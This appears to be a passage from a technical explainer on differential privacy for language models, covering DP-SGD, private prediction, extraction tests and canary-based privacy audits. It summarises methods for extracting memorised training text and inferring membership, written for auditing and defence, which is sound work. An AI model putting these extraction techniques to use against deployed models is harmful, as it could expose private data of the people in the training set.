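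Differential privacy doesn't protect people from what a model learns about the population, whatever the privacy unit. Suppose a hospital trains a model with a very small ε, and the model learns that nearly everyone who takes a certain drug has a certain illness. Anyone who learns this from the model and knows that Omar takes the drug can infer that he probably has the illness, even if he was never a patient there. The guarantee ensures only that Omar's record made little difference to this conclusion. To prevent the inference, the hospital would have to keep the model from learning the link between the drug and the illness.

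Apparent leaks are hard to interpret because a model can also produce such text by generalising. When Ganesh and colleagues trained language models with various amounts of noise, some memorised text seemed to remain even at the highest levels. After examining the examples, they attributed most of them to generalisation, as when a model continues "12345" with "6789". A model may likewise complete someone's e-mail address correctly by following the company's usual pattern of first name, dot, surname. The person may reasonably feel exposed whether the model memorised the address or inferred it, but more noise would not help if it was inferred.

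### Attackers who never see the weights

DP-SGD protects against an attacker who holds the model's parameters. Many companies keep the parameters on their own servers and show users only the generated text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) argue in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that DP-SGD protects such companies against an attacker they do not face, and that its noise and clipping reduce model quality more than necessary.

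The alternative is private prediction, which adds the randomness to the model's answers. Its privacy loss grows with each query, whereas users can query a DP-SGD model any number of times without further loss. PMixED, an earlier private prediction system, trains several models on private data and moves their predictions closer to those of a public model. The longer the text it has to produce within a fixed privacy budget, the closer it must move them, and the less the private data contributes.

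Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani reduce this drawback by adding noise only where the private data makes a difference. They start from a public GPT-2 small and make 128 overlapping selections of the private records, with each record in exactly 64. They train one LoRA adapter on each selection and choose one selection at random as the real one. All 128 adapters vote on every token. If they agree, the vote reveals nothing about which selection is real, so the system releases the token without noise. If they disagree, the system adds noise to the vote of the adapter trained on the real selection, in proportion to the disagreement.

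The guarantee limits how much the output reveals about which selection of records was used. Each token may reveal at most 2⁻³² nats, so a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023 nats. By a standard inequality, an attacker's success rate can rise above its starting value by at most the square root of half this amount, which is 1.08 percentage points. Each record starts with an even chance of being in the real selection, so no membership attack can be right more than 51.08% of the time. At this setting, the system kept 74% of the improvement that fine-tuning gives without privacy. In a matched comparison, it kept 98% of what it could achieve without noise, while PMixED kept at most 56%.

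These are good results for a small model, but the guarantee is much narrower than DP-SGD's. It assumes that the attacker already knows all the private records and all 128 adapters, and it hides only which selection is real. In one test, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made the adapters memorise an artificial secret. Attackers could not tell whether the real adapter had trained on it, but the system printed the secret about equally often either way, because the 64 adapters that had seen it voted for it. With DP-SGD, the e^ε · p limit applies to the content of the secret itself.

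The token budget is also small for a public service, since a million tokens is only about 1,000 long answers. After a billion tokens at the same setting, the limit on membership inference would rise to about 83%. The system also has to evaluate all 128 adapters for every token it produces.

Developers have practical reasons to plan for an attacker who has the weights. Balle and colleagues point out that developers often publish their models and that a determined attacker can reverse-engineer one that ships inside a product. Google released VaultGemma's parameters for anyone to download, so protection that depended on hiding them would have been useless.

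The ε of DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, which reveals more than the final parameters or the generated text. Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100 artificial secrets and attacked the finished model. At ε = 1, the attack did about as well as the best possible attack on a comparable noisy measurement, but at ε = 10 it fell well short of that, possibly because the model memorised some secrets early and later forgot them.

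Hayes and colleagues note that a smaller ε for the final model has been proved only in some special settings. A company that hides a language model's weights can expect less leakage than ε allows, but it therefore cannot claim a smaller ε. It can reasonably accept a somewhat larger ε for a model that will stay on its servers, as long as it tests the model for leakage. If it may later publish the model or put it on phones, it should choose ε for that case from the start, because it cannot add protection after training without losing quality.

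## Testing a trained model for leakage

The value of ε limits what any attack could learn about one record, while a leakage test measures what a particular attack learns from a particular model. The two main kinds of test are extraction tests and privacy audits. In an extraction test, developers prompt the model with the start of a training text and check whether it reproduces the rest. In a privacy audit, they plant artificial records, called canaries, in the training data, attack the model and convert the attack's success into a lower bound on ε.

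An extraction test can find memorised text that the guarantee allows, such as a passage that occurs in thousands of records. An audit can show that a stated ε is too low. Neither can prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

### Extraction tests

The standard extraction test uses a sequence of 100 consecutive tokens from the training data. The developer gives the model the first 50, lets it generate 50 more and compares them with the real continuation. The test uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step.

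A 50-token match rarely happens by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues ran this test on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. The model reproduced 0.74% of the first group word for word. It reproduced one passage from the second group, but that text turned out to be in the training data too.

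A leakage test that uses unusual prompts needs a comparison with text the model has not seen. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With this method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

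*VaultGemma* ran this test on a million training passages, spread evenly across the data sources. It found no memorisation, either exact or approximate. An approximate match is one where the output differs from the real text by an edit distance of up to 10%. The non-private Gemma models all showed some memorisation, though the newer ones showed less. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 training recipe, so improvements in the recipe cannot explain its result.

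The model may have memorised some training data even though the test found no matches in a million passages. If it could complete more than about 3 in a million training passages, a random sample of this size would have at least a 95% chance of including one. The result is therefore compatible with the model completing up to about 38,000 of its roughly 12.7 billion training sequences. A random sample also contains few of the passages that a model is most likely to memorise. When Diwan and colleagues tested VaultGemma on frequently repeated passages instead, it completed 7.6% of them.

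### What greedy, word-for-word tests miss

A greedy test checks only one output per prompt, but chatbots usually sample their text at random. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026), a research team's online summary of its work, gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When prompted with the start of a sentence, Llama 1 13B's most likely continuation ends with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so the greedy test detects no extraction. The exact text still has a probability of 14.3%, so random sampling would produce it about once in seven attempts.

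A tester can compute the probability that a model will reproduce the last 50 tokens of a passage, given the text before them, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to those tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the result is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token.

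Near matches are much harder to count, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens in a 50-token passage. Sampling would need about 100,000 attempts per passage for a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold. The method in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) builds the continuation token by token, keeps the 20 most likely partial versions at each step, and adds up the probabilities of the finished versions that are close to the real text. The sum is a lower bound, since the search may miss some versions, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

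They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table shows the share of passages that counted as extractable:

| Test | Exact text only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most thorough test found about four times as many memorized passages as the standard test. Match rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the training cutoff, so false matches from the looser criteria do not explain the increase.

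The gap between the exact and near-match tests can be larger for heavily memorized text. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, the near-match test found 1,606 passages that the exact probability test missed. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had zero probability because the sampling rule allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The differences from the original text were often trivial, such as a space after a dash.

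VaultGemma's leakage test allowed small edits but, as far as its description shows, checked only greedy outputs. Computing the probability that the model outputs the training text would be a stronger test, but OLMo's results don't show how much leakage it would find in a model with no greedy matches.

A tolerance of five edits suits prose better than secrets. If each digit is one token, a continuation could get five digits of a ten-digit phone number wrong and still count as a match. A test for personal data should look for the secret itself, in any reasonable format. It should also allow for paraphrase, since a generated clinical note can reveal a diagnosis in entirely different words from the original. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that comparing the meaning of texts may reveal leakage that string matching misses.

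Even with a threshold as low as 0.1%, a test that counts only passages the model is likely enough to generate misses most of the memorised text in some books. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a newer book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher probability than anything in the newer one, but only 12.3% of the text would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

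The rest of the memorised text is at little risk from people who can only chat with the model. But someone with the parameters can compute the probability of any text and use it to check whether a suspected record was in the training data. Privacy audits measure this kind of leakage.

### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

An audit uses the limit on membership inference in reverse. Since a correct guarantee requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, an attack with known success rates implies

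ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose an attack detects 10% of the canaries that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the true ε is at least ln(0.09999/0.01), or about 2.3. This audit would disprove a claim of ε = 2, and would be consistent with a claim of ε = 8 but wouldn't confirm it.

The auditor only estimates these rates, so the bound must allow for sampling error. Suppose the 10% true-positive rate and 1% false-positive rate come from 1,000 independent trials with the canary and 1,000 without it. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is then at least 8.2% and the false-positive rate at most 1.8%. The bound falls to about 1.5, which no longer contradicts a claim of ε = 2. With only 100 trials of each kind, the same observed rates give no positive bound.

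The classic form of the audit requires a separate training run for each trial, so this example would take 2,000 runs. That is possible for small image classifiers but infeasible for large language models.

### Audits with one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to get a valid bound by planting many canaries at once:

1. Create a set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
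2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for instance by how much training lowered its loss.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the others.
5. Compute a lower bound on ε from the number of correct guesses.

If δ = 0, no attacker can guess a coin flip correctly with probability above e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. The guesses within one run aren't independent, because all the canaries influence the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is still no larger than it would be if the guesses were independent and each correct with this maximum probability, apart from a small correction for δ. For example, 80 correct guesses out of 100 give an estimate of ε = 1.4, and allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence gives a lower bound just under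 1.

One test used an image classifier with a claimed ε of 4. An attacker who saw every intermediate version of the model and could choose the canaries' gradients got a lower bound of 1.8 on ε. This was the highest of several bounds, each computed with a different number of guesses, so the true confidence is somewhat lower than the stated 95%.

The number of guesses also limits how large an ε an audit can establish. With 100 guesses, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 99% confidence, the audited ε cannot exceed 2.99 even if every guess is right. Confirming a true ε of 8 at 95% confidence would take about 8,900 guesses, all correct. An audited ε of 3 may therefore mean that the attack reached this limit, so auditors should publish the limit with the result.

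Several researchers have since tried to tighten the bound. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method of Steinke and colleagues gives a loose bound even for a single release with Gaussian noise, whatever settings the auditor chooses. One reason is that turning scores into yes-or-no guesses discards information. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the full scores. They show that the normalised sum of the scores approaches a normal distribution when the attacker sees every step of DP-SGD, and use this to get tighter bounds from one run.

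### Canaries for language models

The amount of leakage an audit can detect is limited by how much its canaries leak. Language-model developers have often used strings of random tokens as canaries, which seem easy to recognise but are hard for a model to learn in a few steps. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead tried canaries made of a stretch of text followed by a secret, usually a single token that rarely or never occurs elsewhere in the data.

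Their strongest design on average uses a new vocabulary entry for each secret. These tokens appear nowhere else in the training data, so the rest of the data does little to obscure the canaries' traces. The developer can remove the entries from the model after training.

An attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B trained without differential privacy found 49.6% of these canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% of random-token canaries. Ignoring sampling error, these rates imply lower bounds on ε of 3.9 and 1.4. Both are far below the true ε, which is infinite for ordinary training, but testing with random tokens would have made the model look much safer.

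Panda and colleagues then trained GPT-2 small with DP-SGD at ε = 4. The attacker saw only the probabilities that the finished model gave to tokens, as some users of a commercial model do. The language-model rows of this table are averages over two datasets, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA:

| Audit | What the attacker could use | Claimed ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, image classifier | Every training step, chosen gradients | 4 | 1.8 |
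| Panda and colleagues, new-token canaries | Probabilities from the final model | 4 | 0.97 |
| Panda and colleagues, random-token canaries | Probabilities from the final model | 4 | 0.09 |

Even the better language-model audit obtained a nonzero ε only under favourable conditions. Each canary entered about 100 batches, and the training loss counted only the secret token. The audited ε was zero either when the loss covered the whole sequence, as in pretraining, or when each canary entered about one batch. Each VaultGemma sequence entered only about four to six batches, so this kind of audit would probably have found nothing even if the code had contained a serious error.

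Newer canaries look more like real data. To audit a model fine-tuned on the Enron e-mails, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had Gemma 3 invent e-mails from an American energy company. They sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, so the e-mails were odd but often still readable. Creating these canaries requires knowing only the general format of the private data, so it uses none of the privacy budget. They leaked more than the other designs in most tests. The best temperature rose with the number of parameters being trained, because a small LoRA adapter can't learn very random text.

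An auditor cannot plant canaries in the training data of a model that is already trained. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) proposes using random strings that occur naturally in training data, such as SSH keys and cryptographic hashes. The auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to serve as non-members.

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private text and release only new text that it generates. Mitchell and colleagues tested this approach for leakage by training a second model on 100,000 e-mails generated by the first and then attacking the second. The attack still detected canaries that had occurred ten times in the original training data, and reconstructed some of them, although the second model leaked much less than the first. The first model was trained without differential privacy. With it, the guarantee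 would also have covered the generated e-mails, by the post-processing property.

### Why the audited ε is usually lower

The gap between 4 and 0.97 could mean that the theory overstates the leakage or that the attack is too weak. The strongest audits suggest that the theory is nearly exact for the attacker it assumes. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that audits have come within 30% of the claimed ε in a wide range of settings, including some where the attacker plants one picture and sees only the final model. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that canaries designed by an optimisation program gave bounds several times higher than earlier one-run audits did, though the gains were less consistent at ε = 1.

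For language models, much of the gap between the audited and proven privacy loss probably comes from weak attacks and limited access. The audited figure is only a lower bound, so a better attack could raise it without any change to the model.

Modi and colleagues show that the audited lower bound on ε can be far below the claimed value. During training, they score each record by how unusual it is under the current private model and leave out the most unusual ones. They prove that the filtered run has the same ε as ordinary DP-SGD, because a record's score depends on the other records only through the privately trained model. Audits of the filtered run gave a lower bound close to zero, and filtering reduced accuracy very little.

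A low audit result after filtered training has two possible explanations. The training may leak less, or the filter may catch current canaries because they are so unusual, while other records remain exposed. Neither canaries designed to evade the filter nor a check of whether other records became easier to detect revealed leakage comparable to that of unfiltered training. This makes the first explanation more plausible, but the developer should still publish the ε from the accountant, as with any low audit result.

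### How much DP-SGD protects in practice

Noise that is far too weak for a useful guarantee can still reduce leakage. Carlini, Liu and colleagues found this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), the paper that introduced canaries for language models. They planted random secrets and ranked all possible secrets by the probability that the trained model gave them. The exposure of a planted secret is

log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

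*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) measures exposure using planted sentences of the form "My ID is" followed by a random six-digit number. A planted number that ranks first among the million possible numbers has an exposure of 19.93, while one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1 and is probably not memorised. Carlini and colleagues found that DP-SGD lowered exposure even when the noise was so weak that ε was practically meaningless.

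Mitchell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a noise multiplier of 1/256. The formal guarantee was μ ≈ 13,000, far weaker than the μ of about 1.7 that often corresponds to ε = 8. The noise still made canaries much harder to detect than clipping alone did after the same number of steps. After longer training restored the model's quality, every older type of canary stayed below the level where an attack finds 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. Only the invented e-mails exceeded that level, so a developer using the older canaries would have concluded that this noise was enough.

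At stronger and more typical settings, some personal information can still leak. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on legal cases, health-care text and e-mails. Differential privacy for each sentence greatly reduced the leakage, but about 3% of the personal information still leaked. The same name or address often occurs in many sentences, and a guarantee for one sentence gives little protection to such repeated text.

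Two models with the same guarantee can also differ in how much they memorise. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found considerable variation among language models fine-tuned with DP-SGD to the same ε and δ but with different batch sizes, numbers of steps and learning rates. The settings that gave the best model quality often led to the most memorisation, so the usual practice of fixing ε and tuning for quality can increase leakage. Developers should run leakage tests on several good configurations and, when quality is similar, choose the one that leaks least. If the canaries are artificial and quality is measured on public data, the comparison uses little of the private data, but the private training runs still count towards the privacy budget.

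An attack's average accuracy can hide severe leakage from a few records. Suppose a defence completely exposes 10 records in 1,000 and fully protects the rest. An attacker who guesses membership for equal numbers of members and non-members is right about 50.5% of the time, barely better than random guessing. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) criticise such averages in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They re-examined five defences without a privacy proof and found that earlier tests had understated the leakage of the most vulnerable records by about a factor of ten. None of the five was competitive with DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though that DP-SGD used an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

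A useful leakage report gives the attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 1%, for the most exposed kind of record. It also describes the canaries, how often each one appeared in training and the largest ε that the audit could have detected. The developer should run the same attack on a model trained without noise. If the attack also fails on that model, its failure on the private model is not evidence of protection.
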